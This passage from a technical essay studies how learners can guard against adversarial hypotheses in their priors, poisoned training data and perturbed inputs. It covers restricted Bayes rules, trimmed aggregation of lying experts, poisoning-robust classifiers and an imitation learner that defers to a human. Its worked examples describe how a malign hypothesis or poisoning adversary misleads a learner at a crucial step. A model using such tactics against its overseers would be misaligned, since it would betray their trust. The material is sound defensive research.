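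With this definition and p between 0 and 0.1, trusting the prior has a regret of 0.4 and hedging has a regret of 1. The learner therefore trusts its prior, whereas minimax over the same range led it to hedge. It would switch to hedging only if p could exceed 1/7. Minimax regret can give less protection than a developer expects from a rule that considers worst cases.

### Setting a limit on the worst case

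Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise that uses a prior without relying on it completely. The statistician first sets a limit on the worst-case expected loss, somewhat above the lowest achievable value. The *restricted Bayes rule* is the rule within that limit that has the lowest average loss under a prior guessed from experience.

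Someone who thinks an adversary is 5 per cent likely would normally trust the prior, for an expected loss of 1.95. If they refuse to risk losing more than 7, their best option is hedging, with an expected loss of 2.25. Hedging reduces their worst loss from 20 to 7 but raises their expected loss by 0.30. Lowering the limit to 6 would force them to ignore the prior, which raises their expected loss to 5.05. Reducing the worst loss from 7 to 6 thus adds 2.80 to the expected loss, more than nine times the increase from reducing it from 20 to 7.

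The restricted rule is also an ordinary Bayes rule for a different prior. To see why, replace the limit with a price λ on the worst-case loss. For a suitable λ, the restricted rule minimises

average loss under π0 + λ × worst-case loss

where π0 is the guessed prior. Choose ε so that λ = ε/(1 − ε), and multiply everything by 1 − ε. The quantity to minimise becomes

(1 − ε) × average loss under π0 + ε × worst-case loss

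The worst-case loss equals the average loss under a prior q that puts all its weight on the cases where the loss is largest. The learner therefore minimises its largest average loss over all priors of the form (1 − ε)π0 + εq, which is the epsilon-contamination class from the previous section. Under general conditions, the *minimax theorem* implies that this class has a least favourable prior and that the restricted rule is the Bayes rule for that prior. These conditions usually require that the learner can randomise or choose from a continuous range of actions.

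In the table, the least favourable q assigns probability 1 to an adversary. A prior probability of 0.05 then becomes 0.05 + 0.95ε, which exceeds the 1/14 needed for hedging when ε is above 0.023. So this person would make the same choice whether they set a limit of 7 or allowed a 2.3 per cent chance that the prior was wrong in the worst way.

The forecaster from the worked example can also use such a limit, without identifying which hypothesis is adversarial. Suppose its expected log loss at each step must stay below 1 nat, whichever of H, D and N is true. At step 101 the mixture would give the true outcome a probability of 0.108, which breaks the limit if H is true. The forecaster has to raise that probability to 0.37, which reduces its loss on that step from 2.23 nats to 0.99.

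But the limit also applies to N. From the sixth step onwards, the mixture's forecast would lose more than 1 nat on average if every outcome were a coin toss, so the forecaster has to stay at 0.84 when it would otherwise have approached 0.99. By step 100 this has added about 15 nats of loss, while it reduces the loss at step 101 by 1.2 nats. The objection to minimax applies here too, since N has almost no weight left by then. If the forecaster stops applying the limit to N once N's weight is negligible, the limit adds no loss during those later steps, because H and D make the same forecast.

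### The price of capping a prior's influence

In the best-studied example, the learner estimates a number θ from a measurement X, whose error is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so X ~ N(θ, 1). The prior for θ is N(0, 1), and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. Statisticians call the expected loss for a given θ the *risk* at that θ.

Ignoring the prior means reporting X itself, which has a risk of 1 whatever θ is. The Bayes estimate is X/2, because the prior and the measurement are equally precise. Its risk is

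1/4 + θ²/4

The first term comes from the measurement's error and the second from pulling the estimate towards zero. The average of θ² under the prior is 1, so the average risk is 0.5, half the risk of reporting X and ignoring the prior. But the risk at a single θ has no upper limit, and at θ = 5 it is 6.5. The Bayes estimate is worse than reporting X whenever θ is further than 1.73 from zero, which happens about 8 per cent of the time even if the prior is correct.

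In 1971 Efron and Morris suggested compromises between the two estimates, now known as *limited translation* rules. The learner pulls X halfway towards zero but never moves it by more than a cap c:

- if X is between −2c and 2c, the estimate is X/2
- if X is further out, the estimate is X moved towards zero by c

Write g(X) for the estimate minus X. Expanding the square gives a risk of 1 + E[g²] + 2E[(X − θ)g]. For normal errors, integration by parts shows that E[(X − θ)g] is the expected slope of g, a result known as Stein's lemma. The risk is therefore

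1 + E[g² + 2 × slope of g]

Between −2c and 2c, g² is at most c² and the slope is −1/2, so the bracket is at most c² − 1. Outside that range, g² is c² and the slope is 0, so the bracket is c². So the risk never exceeds 1 + c². It approaches this bound as θ grows, because the estimate is then almost always X moved by the full amount c.

For the average risk, start from the Bayes estimate's 0.5 and add the expected squared difference between the two estimates. They differ only when |X|/2 exceeds c, and then by |X|/2 − c. Under the prior, X has variance 2. Writing d for c√2, the addition comes to

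(1 + d²)(1 − Φ(d)) − d × φ(d)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(d) is the probability that such a variable falls below d. The table gives the results. Its last column shows the level of contamination that corresponds to each cap.

| Cap c | Worst-case risk | Average risk if the prior is right | Share of the prior's benefit kept | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the prior) | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
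| 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.775 | 45% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.640 | 72% | 0.29 |
| 0.707 | 1.5 | 0.575 | 85% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.528 | 94% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 0.504 | 99% | 0.006 |
| None (full Bayes) | no limit | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |

A cap of 1 raises the average risk by 0.028, or about 6 per cent, and limits the worst-case risk to 2. If θ is usually drawn from the prior but occasionally equals 5, the cap reduces the risk by about 4.5 whenever θ equals 5. It therefore lowers the overall average risk if this happens in more than about one in 160 cases.

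As the cap tightens, the average risk added for each unit taken off the worst case grows quickly. Lowering the cap from 1 to 0.707 adds 0.09 units of average risk per unit of worst-case risk removed. This ratio rises to 0.26 between 0.707 and 0.5, 0.72 between 0.5 and 0.25, and 3.6 when the last of the prior's influence is removed. At any given cap, the ratio for a small further reduction is exactly ε/(1 − ε), the λ of the derivation above. A developer who can't decide on a cap directly could therefore decide how much average risk they would accept for each unit of worst-case risk removed.

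The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* predicts the batting averages of 18 baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 attempts each. One method estimates the prior from all 18 players and pulls each early average towards the group's. Its total squared error is only 28 per cent of that from using the early averages alone. But it lowers the prediction for Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, from 0.400 to 0.294, and he went on to hit 0.346. Capping the pull at one standard deviation (0.066) gives a prediction of 0.334. According to the chapter, the cap loses only about 10 per cent of the method's overall advantage.

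These small losses in accuracy depend on having X, a direct measurement that the learner can rely on when the prior seems wrong. The forecaster has no such measurement at step 101, where its only information about the next outcome comes through hypotheses that it might distrust. If it limits their influence, its forecast will be close to 50%.

### Computing the exact rule

The capped estimate is very close to the restricted Bayes rule for the normal prior, but not identical. The cap solves a slightly different problem, in which the contamination can give X any distribution. The restricted Bayes rule allows only distributions that X could have if some θ produced it with normal error. The exact rule was hard to compute for decades, and James Berger called it "extremely messy" in a 1985 textbook.

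Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, show that modern optimisation software can compute it quickly for any starting prior. They use the fact that the Bayes rule for a prior has an average risk of 1 minus the *Fisher information* of X, the average squared slope of the logarithm of X's density. For the normal prior this information is 1/2, which gives the risk of 0.5. The least favourable contamination is therefore the one that minimises the Fisher information. On a fine grid of values, finding it is a convex problem, so the software cannot get stuck at a false optimum.

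The worst contamination is discrete, and its weight falls almost exponentially away from the centre. The resulting estimate oscillates slightly around the capped one for large X. In simulations at ε = 0.2, Koenker and Gu found the following risks for three priors.

| Prior for θ | Average risk, full Bayes | Average risk, capped | Average risk, exact | Worst case, capped | Worst case, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
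| Normal, variance 1 | 0.503 | 0.601 | 0.597 | 1.38 | 1.36 |
| Uniform from −2 to 2 | 0.551 | 0.675 | 0.669 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Half on −2, half on 2 | 0.275 | 0.481 | 0.409 | 1.69 | 1.67 |

For the first two priors, the exact rule is hardly better than the simple cap. For the third, its average risk is 15 per cent lower than the cap's, so the extra computation is worthwhile. Guarding against errors in the prior raises the average risk most for the third prior, which is also the most informative. The exact rule raises it by 49 per cent there, compared with 19 per cent for the normal prior.

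Protection can also come without any loss of accuracy. Suppose θ is known to lie between −1 and 1, and the prior puts half its weight on each end. The Bayes estimate then has a worst-case risk of about 0.45, the lowest any rule can achieve, so the exact restricted rule leaves it unchanged. But Koenker and Gu prove that the capped version has a higher risk at every value of θ in the range, so adding the cap as a precaution would reduce accuracy without providing any protection.

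They also study the case where the prior is unknown and the learner estimates it from many similar problems, as in the baseball example. As the number of problems grows, the extra average risk from using an estimate goes to zero. At ε = 0.1 with the normal prior, the exact rule has an average risk of 0.580 with a prior estimated from 100 problems, against 0.548 with the known prior. With 1,000 problems the figures are 0.554 and 0.550. The worst-case risk rises only from 1.64 to 1.69 with 100 problems. This is encouraging for a learner that may face unusual cases, because the limit on worst-case risk also applies to cases unlike those used to estimate the prior.

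### When some of the advisers lie

A learner may also have to combine forecasts from several sources without knowing which are adversarial. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) find the minimax regret rule for one version of this problem. Each of n experts answers yes or no. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. Up to k of the experts are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest experts' answers, and can coordinate.

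They reject worst-case loss because every rule does badly when no expert knows anything, so the worst case cannot separate good rules from bad ones. They instead measure regret against a comparator who sees only the honest answers and knows exactly how those answers relate to the truth.

If the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), the best rule is the *truncated mean*. It discards the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the rest, as some sports do with judges' scores. Its regret is

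e × (1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ)

where e is the chance that a single honest expert is wrong and γ is the share of liars. This depends on the share and not on the number of experts, so consulting more experts doesn't help if the share of liars stays the same.

If experts are wrong 20 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the regret is 0.20 even with no liars, because the comparator can exploit correlations that the learner has no information about. The regret rises to 0.225 with 10 per cent liars and 0.267 with 20 per cent. At 37.5 per cent it reaches 0.5, which is no better than always predicting 0.5, and beyond that point the best rule is to ignore the experts.

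Using the rule requires knowing k. Guo and Kong find that misjudging k increases the regret roughly in proportion to the error. With a hundred of these experts, discarding ten answers at each end when nobody is lying raises the worst-case regret from 0.20 to 0.222. Discarding none when ten experts are lying raises it from 0.225 to 0.28. In the insurance terms that Anscombe used for outliers, the premium is 0.022 and the protection is 0.055. On these worst-case figures, discarding the answers is worthwhile if the chance of ten liars is above about 29 per cent.

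Under squared error, the learner forecasts more cautiously and needs more knowledge. If it doesn't know how accurate the honest experts are or how likely the event was beforehand, its best rule is to always forecast 0.5, which has a regret of 0.25. If it does know, then in the same example with 10 per cent liars, the best rule keeps every forecast between 0.225 and 0.775, even when the experts are unanimous, and has a regret of 0.174.

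Guo and Kong tested this second rule on image classifiers. They trained 100 models on random subsets of the CIFAR-10 collection of labelled pictures and added adversarial models that always contradicted the majority. Their rule had the lowest squared-error regret, but a plain majority vote was nearly as good because most of the non-adversarial models were right. When there were only a few added models and they answered at random, simple averaging did better, because the rule gave up accuracy to protect against a coordinated attack that was not present.

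Such a rule would not have protected the forecaster from D, which held nine times H's weight. A truncated mean works only when adversarial hypotheses hold a minority of the prior's weight, and nothing guarantees that they do.

Paul Christiano, whose blog post began the debate about malign priors, has a result that holds even when an overwhelming majority of users are dishonest. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) considers many users who each make repeated decisions by choosing among M experts. After each decision, a user sees how every expert would have done and posts the results for others to learn from. Dishonest users can post anything. The comparator is the single expert that would have been best for the honest users as a group.

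Up to constant factors, each honest user's regret over t decisions is

- √(t × log M) if everyone learns alone
- √(t × log M ÷ h) if the h honest users know one another and pool their results
- √(t × (log M ÷ h + log(1/α))) under Christiano's algorithm, where α is the honest share and is below a half

With a million experts and 100 honest users among 1,000, the three values are in the ratio 3.7 to 0.37 to 1.6. The algorithm removes more than half the regret of learning alone, even though nine users in ten may be lying. But the honest users still have about four times the regret they would have if they knew whom to trust. The term log(1/α) accounts for their not knowing this, much as ln(1/w) accounted for not knowing the true hypothesis. Some extra regret of this kind is unavoidable even if everyone is honest, because if the users fall into 1/α groups with different tastes, each user has to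 find out which group they belong to.

In the algorithm, each expert learns which users to advise. An expert gains influence when its advice turns out better than what the user would otherwise have followed, and it stops advising users whose reports lower its standing. A dishonest user's false reports therefore mostly affect the advice that user receives. The algorithm needs a separate weight for every pair of expert and user, which comes to a billion weights in the example. Christiano lists reducing this memory use as an open problem.

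Another open problem is the case where users see only the result of the expert they followed. Christiano expects the regret to be considerably larger in that case, as it was for learners that choose actions. Because the limit covers only total regret, a dishonest user can post one false result just before a crucial decision and still stay within the limit. This would be much like D's error at step 101.

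## Trade-offs measured for corrupted data and perturbed inputs

Most measurements of how much accuracy a learner loses when it is made robust come from two related problems: false entries in the data, and small changes to the inputs of a trained system. Whether these figures also apply to a learner whose prior contains an adversarial hypothesis depends on what causes the loss in each problem.

### False readings

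Peter Huber's model of corrupted data has the same form as the contaminated priors described earlier, but the readings are contaminated instead of the prior. A share 1 − ε of the readings comes from a normal distribution, and the remaining share ε can come from any distribution. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, first published in 1964, Huber (1992) derives an estimate of the normal distribution's centre that is a compromise between the mean and the median.

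The calculation of Huber's estimate starts with a guess. Each step moves every reading that is more than k standard deviations from the guess to exactly that distance, then takes the average of all the readings as the next guess. The steps repeat until the guess stops changing. For example, if the readings are 9.2, 9.7, 10, 10.3, 10.8 and 60, and sound readings have a standard deviation of 1, the mean is 18.3. With k = 1.345, Huber's estimate is 10.27, and it would still be 10.27 if the last reading were 600. The median, 10.15, is also barely affected by the false reading, but it makes less use of the sound ones.

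When the errors are normal, the usual tuning of 1.345 gives 95 per cent efficiency, according to TU Berlin's *Robust Estimation*, while the median's efficiency is 64 per cent. The table also gives the largest lasting error, in standard deviations of a single reading. This is the furthest that false readings can shift the estimate, however many readings there are.

| Estimate | Clean readings needed to match the mean of 100 | Largest lasting error, 1% false | Largest lasting error, 10% false |
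|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | no limit | no limit |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 105 | 0.017 | 0.18 |
| Median | 157 | 0.013 | 0.14 |

If 1 per cent of readings are false, the lasting error they cause in Huber's estimate can exceed the ordinary sampling error after about 4,000 readings. Collecting more data of the same quality then hardly improves the estimate.

No estimate can remove this error completely, because different true centres can produce the same data. For example, a centre slightly below zero with false readings on the right can give the same distribution of readings as a centre slightly above zero with false readings on the left. The median has the smallest possible lasting error in the worst case, but it varies more from sample to sample. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, therefore choose estimates by both their variance and their lasting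 error. The variance matters more when there are few readings, but the lasting error outweighs it as the number of readings grows.

### Classifiers trained on corrupted examples

The same ambiguity limits a learner that sorts inputs into two classes. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out the smallest error a learner can guarantee when an adversary corrupts a share η of its training examples. Earlier work had settled this for *deterministic* classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input. Blanc shows that a classifier that sometimes answers at random can guarantee a smaller error.

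Suppose two rules agree on every input except one, which makes up 20 per cent of cases, and the adversary can corrupt 10 per cent of the examples. Whichever rule is true, the adversary can flip half the labels on that input, leaving an even split between yes and no. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer on that input, and if that answer is wrong, it errs on 20 per cent of all cases. A classifier that tosses a coin on that input errs on 10 per cent of all cases on average, whichever rule is true.

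The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee in general when η is 10 per cent.

| What the adversary can do | Deterministic | Randomised | Formula for randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each example with probability η ("malicious noise") | 11.1% | 5.6% | ½ × η/(1 − η) |
| See all the examples, then change any share η of them ("nasty noise") | 20% | 15% | 1.5η |
| The same, when the learner knows how common each input is | 20% | 10% | η |
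| Change only the labels | 20% | 10% | η |

These errors remain with unlimited data. In the second case, a clean set of unlabelled inputs can reduce the error from 15 to 10 per cent, because the learner can then see how common each input is. The learner also needs to know what kind of attack to expect, since Blanc proves that no single algorithm is optimal against both malicious noise and label changes.

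Randomising reduces the average error, but a random guess is still wrong half the time on the disputed input. The lower average would help little if one decision about that input mattered more than all the others. A learner that reports a probability of one half instead of guessing at least shows its user that the answer is uncertain.

Blanc shows that a learner that can only mix rules from its original list cannot reach these optimal errors, even with unlimited data. This result applies to Bayesian mixtures. Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise instead mixes majority votes, each taken among up to seven rules from the list.

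### Whether robustness and accuracy must conflict

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that a trained system classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each input. In adversarial training, the standard defence, an algorithm searches at each training step for the most damaging small change to each input and trains the system on the altered inputs.

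Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that making a classifier robust to perturbed inputs can unavoidably reduce its accuracy on clean inputs. In their toy model, the label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time. Each of many other features is the label times a small number μ, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

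With 10,000 weak features and μ = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse all the weak signals, and the sign of the average is then right only 0.1 per cent of the time. The shift hardly changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95 per cent accurate on both clean and perturbed inputs.

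Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this model. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent clean accuracy has at most 76 per cent. Giving up the weak features lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points, which is worthwhile on average if the adversary attacks more than about 5 per cent of inputs.

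Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that classes of real images are separated, unlike the two overlapping classes in the toy model. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. An attack that small can't make an image closer to another class than to its own, so a classifier that picked the nearest class would be both accurate and robust if it knew the full extent of each class.

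Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods for the observed loss of accuracy. They tested dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training, on photographs of house numbers. It raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and its robust accuracy from 54 to 62 per cent, so at least part of the loss was avoidable. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7 per cent on clean images.

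A robust classifier can exist and still be very hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a constructed dataset in which most features are random +1s and −1s, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern. One more feature has a tiny value whose sign always matches the label. A learner that uses this feature is always right on unperturbed data, but a small perturbation can erase it, so a robust learner has to memorise the arbitrary rule instead. With 26 random features there are 67 million patterns, so a million examples cover at most 1.5 per cent of them, and robust accuracy stays below 51 per cent. Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert also find that more training data reliably improves robust performance on them.

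In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (October 2026), Morris, Murray and Stinson consider classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes. They prove that the boundary most robust to input changes of size up to ε lies within a distance proportional to ε of the most accurate boundary if that boundary is smooth, and proportional to √ε if it has corners. The loss of accuracy is therefore small when ε is small. But their guarantee for finite data may require as many as 1/ε^(3d) examples, where d is the number of input features. For ε = 0.1 and ten features, that is 10^30 examples.

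*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that these models can lose a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. This is compatible with Morris and colleagues' result because the transformers face a fixed-size attack and overlapping classes, as in the toy model.

So the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for some data but avoidable in principle for other data, probably including ordinary photographs. This distinction may not matter much to a developer with a limited training set.

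### What adversarial training loses in practice

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The average loss in the table includes only comparisons where both classifiers have exactly the same architecture, since many of the others use an ordinary classifier with a similar one. The accuracies in the table are for the most robust model on each test.

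| Test and largest allowed change | Average loss of clean accuracy, same architecture | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by 8/255 | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total (Euclidean distance) | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value by 8/255 | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
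| ImageNet, each pixel value by 4/255 | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and later models have reduced the accuracy loss. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 95.8 per cent clean and 75.0 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. On CIFAR-100 they reached 82.5 and 44.1 per cent, which is 7 points more clean accuracy than the most robust model in the table and less than a point lower in robust accuracy. A large part of the measured loss evidently depended on the architecture and training recipe.

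These attacks reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network that Yang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 from 93.8 per cent to zero. If the best ordinary model also fell to zero, Wu and colleagues' model would be more accurate overall once an adversary attacked about 5 per cent of inputs.

Adversarial training also takes far more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for each training step at nine times the usual amount, because of the search for damaging changes to the inputs. Their best model, trained on 300 million synthetic images with more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, reached 74 per cent robust accuracy. They estimated that human-level performance would take about 10^30 operations with the methods of the time.

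People score only about 90 per cent on this test, because some attacks change an image so much that people no longer agree with its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near the same figure. About 10 points of the apparent shortfall therefore come from a flaw in the test.

### Learners that decline to answer

A learner can also avoid errors by answering only when it is safe. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) defines a *robustly reliable* learner as one that gives each answer together with a corruption level η. The answer must be correct as long as the adversary has corrupted at most a share η of the training data and the true classifier is among those the learner considers. This must hold even if the adversary knew the test input in advance and designed the attack around it.

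The learner answers only if every classifier that disagrees with at most a share η of the training labels gives the same label to the test input. If the adversary corrupted no more than that share, the true classifier is among them, so a unanimous answer must be correct. To check for agreement without listing the classifiers, the learner can add many copies of the test input to the data, first with one label and then with the other, and look for a classifier that fits each time. If it finds one that also fits the original data well enough in both cases, the classifiers disagree and it does not answer.

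Suppose a learner has 1,000 examples spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true rule is "yes above 0.5". If the data look clean and the learner allows for 1 per cent corruption, every cut-off between 0.49 and 0.51 remains possible, because each disagrees with at most ten labels. The learner declines to answer within that band, which contains 2 per cent of inputs. An adversary who relabels ten examples next to the true cut-off can shift the band by 0.01, but can't make the learner give a wrong answer.

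Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this guarantee can answer on more inputs. When two low-error classifiers disagree on an input, either could be the true one, and the adversary could have produced the same data in both cases.

The proportion of refusals depends on how flexible the classifiers are. It is small for classifiers that use a single cut-off, but if the class can give any new input either label while fitting the training data equally well, the learner must refuse every new input. Large neural networks are often nearly this flexible, so applying the method to them would require a further reason to exclude most of the classifiers that fit.

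### Which figures carry over to a prior

The errors in the table for corrupted examples are all zero when η is zero. None of the forecaster's record has been falsified, so η is zero here, but D still misleads the forecaster at step 101. Using D's prior weight as η in these formulas would therefore be a mistake.

Losses from corrupted data and from a bad prior also grow differently over time. Suppose an adversary keeps falsifying 1 per cent of the record, so that an outcome with a true probability of 0.99 appears to have a probability of 0.98. A learner that trusts the record will settle on 0.98 and then lose an extra 0.003 nats at every step. After about 1,500 steps, the total exceeds 4.61 nats, the most the forecaster can lose relative to H because of its prior. Clean data eventually correct a bad prior if the true hypothesis has some weight and the forecaster sees every outcome, but the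 correction may come after the step that matters.

Guarding against false data could even leave D with more weight. Huber's method limits the influence of any single reading, and a forecaster could similarly prevent any single observation from changing the odds between two hypotheses by more than a factor of 10. D's error at step 101 would then reduce its weight from 0.90 to 0.47 instead of 0.083.

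Huber's efficiency figures are a good analogy only when the learner has a prior for a quantity and also measures it directly. Capping the prior's influence, as in the limited translation rules of the previous section, then uses the same mathematics as limiting a reading's influence. Huber's tuning constant of 1.345 is optimal for about 6 per cent contamination. For the normal prior in that section, the corresponding cap keeps 93 per cent of the prior's benefit, close to the 95 per cent efficiency for readings. Neither figure applies to the forecaster, which has no direct measurement at step 101.

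The losses of 4 to 14 points from adversarial training shouldn't be used to estimate the accuracy lost by guarding against D, even as an upper or lower limit. In the toy model, the robust classifier is less accurate because it gives up features that contain real information, whereas ignoring D would give up no such information. Adversarial training also requires producing the attack in advance, which can't be done if nobody knows when or how D will err.

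The argument behind these limits applies to adversarial hypotheses better than the numbers do. After a hundred steps, H and D fit the record equally well, just as two classification rules can fit the same corrupted data. If the forecaster has no other reason to prefer either hypothesis and wants to minimize its worst-case loss at step 101, it should give each outcome a probability of 0.5. This is equivalent to the coin toss and loses 0.69 nats whichever hypothesis is right.

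The rule of answering only when all candidates agree also applies here. If H and D were the only candidates, the forecaster would answer for a hundred steps and decline at step 101. But if the prior contained the family of hypotheses described earlier, with one for each possible date of attack, then at every step one of them would disagree with H, and the forecaster would never answer. A Bayesian learner can avoid this only by ignoring some hypotheses whose weight is too small, even though they fit the data perfectly.

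## Predicting only where plausible hypotheses agree

A learner that answers only when its hypotheses agree has to ignore some that have made no mistakes, or it would never answer. The imitation learner that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2021 ignores a hypothesis when its share of the posterior weight is too small, and asks a person for help to the extent that the remaining hypotheses disagree. The main drawback is the time this takes from the person. The paper's theorems put an upper limit on that time, but the limit is far above what the learner needed in the paper's simulation.

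### How the learner decides

The learner imitates a human demonstrator in an environment that never restarts, so it has no separate training period in which mistakes are harmless. Each of its hypotheses gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next, given everything that has happened so far. At each step:

1. The learner ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. It forms the *plausible set*. A hypothesis belongs to this set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it.
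3. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any member of the set gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
4. If the members disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.
5. If it asked, it updates the weights on the demonstrator's choice. If it acted alone, the weights stay as they were.

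In the travel-agent example from the first section, each restaurant recommendation consists of four yes/no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A thousand steps into one run, the best-supported hypothesis gave one combination a probability of 0.22 for the second client, but another plausible hypothesis gave it only 0.11. If that client needed a recommendation, the learner would choose this combination unaided with probability 0.11.

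A hypothesis in the set can lower the probability that the learner takes an action but can't raise it. So as long as the set includes an honest hypothesis, an adversarial one can only make the learner ask for help, and can't make it take any action unaided more often than the honest one predicts.

The set is finite even if the prior contains infinitely many hypotheses. The hypothesis ranked nth can have at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so the set has at most 1/α members. A smaller α makes the learner more cautious, because the set then includes less likely hypotheses. (A related learner uses the same set to veto actions, as the next section explains.)

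### Why the true hypothesis stays in the set

The protection depends on the true hypothesis staying in the set, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it probably does. Let z be one divided by the true hypothesis's posterior weight. When the learner sees the demonstrator take an action a, Bayes' theorem multiplies z by the mixture's probability for a and divides it by the true hypothesis's probability for a. The demonstrator picks actions with exactly the true hypothesis's probabilities, so these cancel in the average:

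expected new z = Σ true(a) × z × mixture(a) ÷ true(a) = z × Σ mixture(a) ≤ z

The sum covers the actions the demonstrator might take. The mixture's probabilities for those actions add up to at most one, so z never rises on average.

In the worked example, z starts at 100 for H. The usual outcome (probability 0.99) lowers it to 55.5 and the rare outcome (probability 0.01) raises it to 4,510, so the average is still 100.

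Now suppose that someone watches z and stops as soon as it reaches 1/α. The average value of z on stopping is at most its starting value, 1/w, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. Since z is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most (1/w) ÷ (1/α), or α/w. Until it does, the true hypothesis has a weight above α, which is enough to keep it in the set because the combined weight of any group of hypotheses is at most one. The true hypothesis therefore stays in the set for the whole run, however long, with a probability of at least

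1 − α/w

For α = 0.001 and w = 0.01, this is 90 per cent. The actual figure for H is about 97 per cent, because H drops out of the set mainly if the rare outcome occurs in one of the first three steps. H can also return, since the learner forms the set again at every step. After a rare outcome at step 1, three ordinary outcomes would bring H back.

The guarantee gives no protection if α is larger than w. If D had begun with two thousand times H's weight, the set at step 101 would contain only D, and the forecaster would follow D without asking anyone. Still, this method tolerates far more adversarial weight than the truncated mean from an earlier section, which fails once adversaries are in the majority.

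### The forecaster with a plausible set

Cohen and colleagues first prove their results for a forecaster who sees every outcome, as in the worked example. The forecaster assigns each outcome its lowest probability under any plausible hypothesis and abstains with the remaining probability.

With α = 0.001, all three hypotheses are in the set at first. H and D give 0.99 to the outcome that occurs and 0.01 to the other, while N gives 0.5 to both. The lowest probabilities for the two outcomes are therefore 0.5 and 0.01, which sum to 0.51, so the forecaster abstains with probability 0.49. N leaves the set after 14 outcomes, and by then the forecaster has abstained about 7 times on average. The unguarded mixture incurs nearly all of its 2.30-nat excess loss relative to H in the same 14 steps, so these abstentions replace forecasts that would have been poor.

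From step 15 to step 100 the forecaster never abstains, because H and D agree. At step 101 each outcome has probability 0.01 under one of them, so the forecaster abstains with probability 0.98.

D's weight then falls to 0.083, which is still enough to keep it in the set. D could force one more abstention by contradicting H again, and would then drop out. The table shows how this changes with α. Its last column gives the theoretical limit on the expected sum of squared abstention probabilities over an endless run, which is

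|X| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where |X| is the number of possible outcomes, here two.

| α | Chance that H ever leaves the set, at most | Average abstentions while N is in the set | Times D can contradict H before dropping out | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10% | 7 | 2 | 5 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 8 | 3 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 12 | 4 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 in a trillion | 25 | 8 | 5 × 10⁴⁵ |

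For α = 0.001, the actual sum of squares on this run is 4.3. The number of abstentions grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so lowering α for extra safety adds few abstentions here, but the limit grows with the cube of 1/α.

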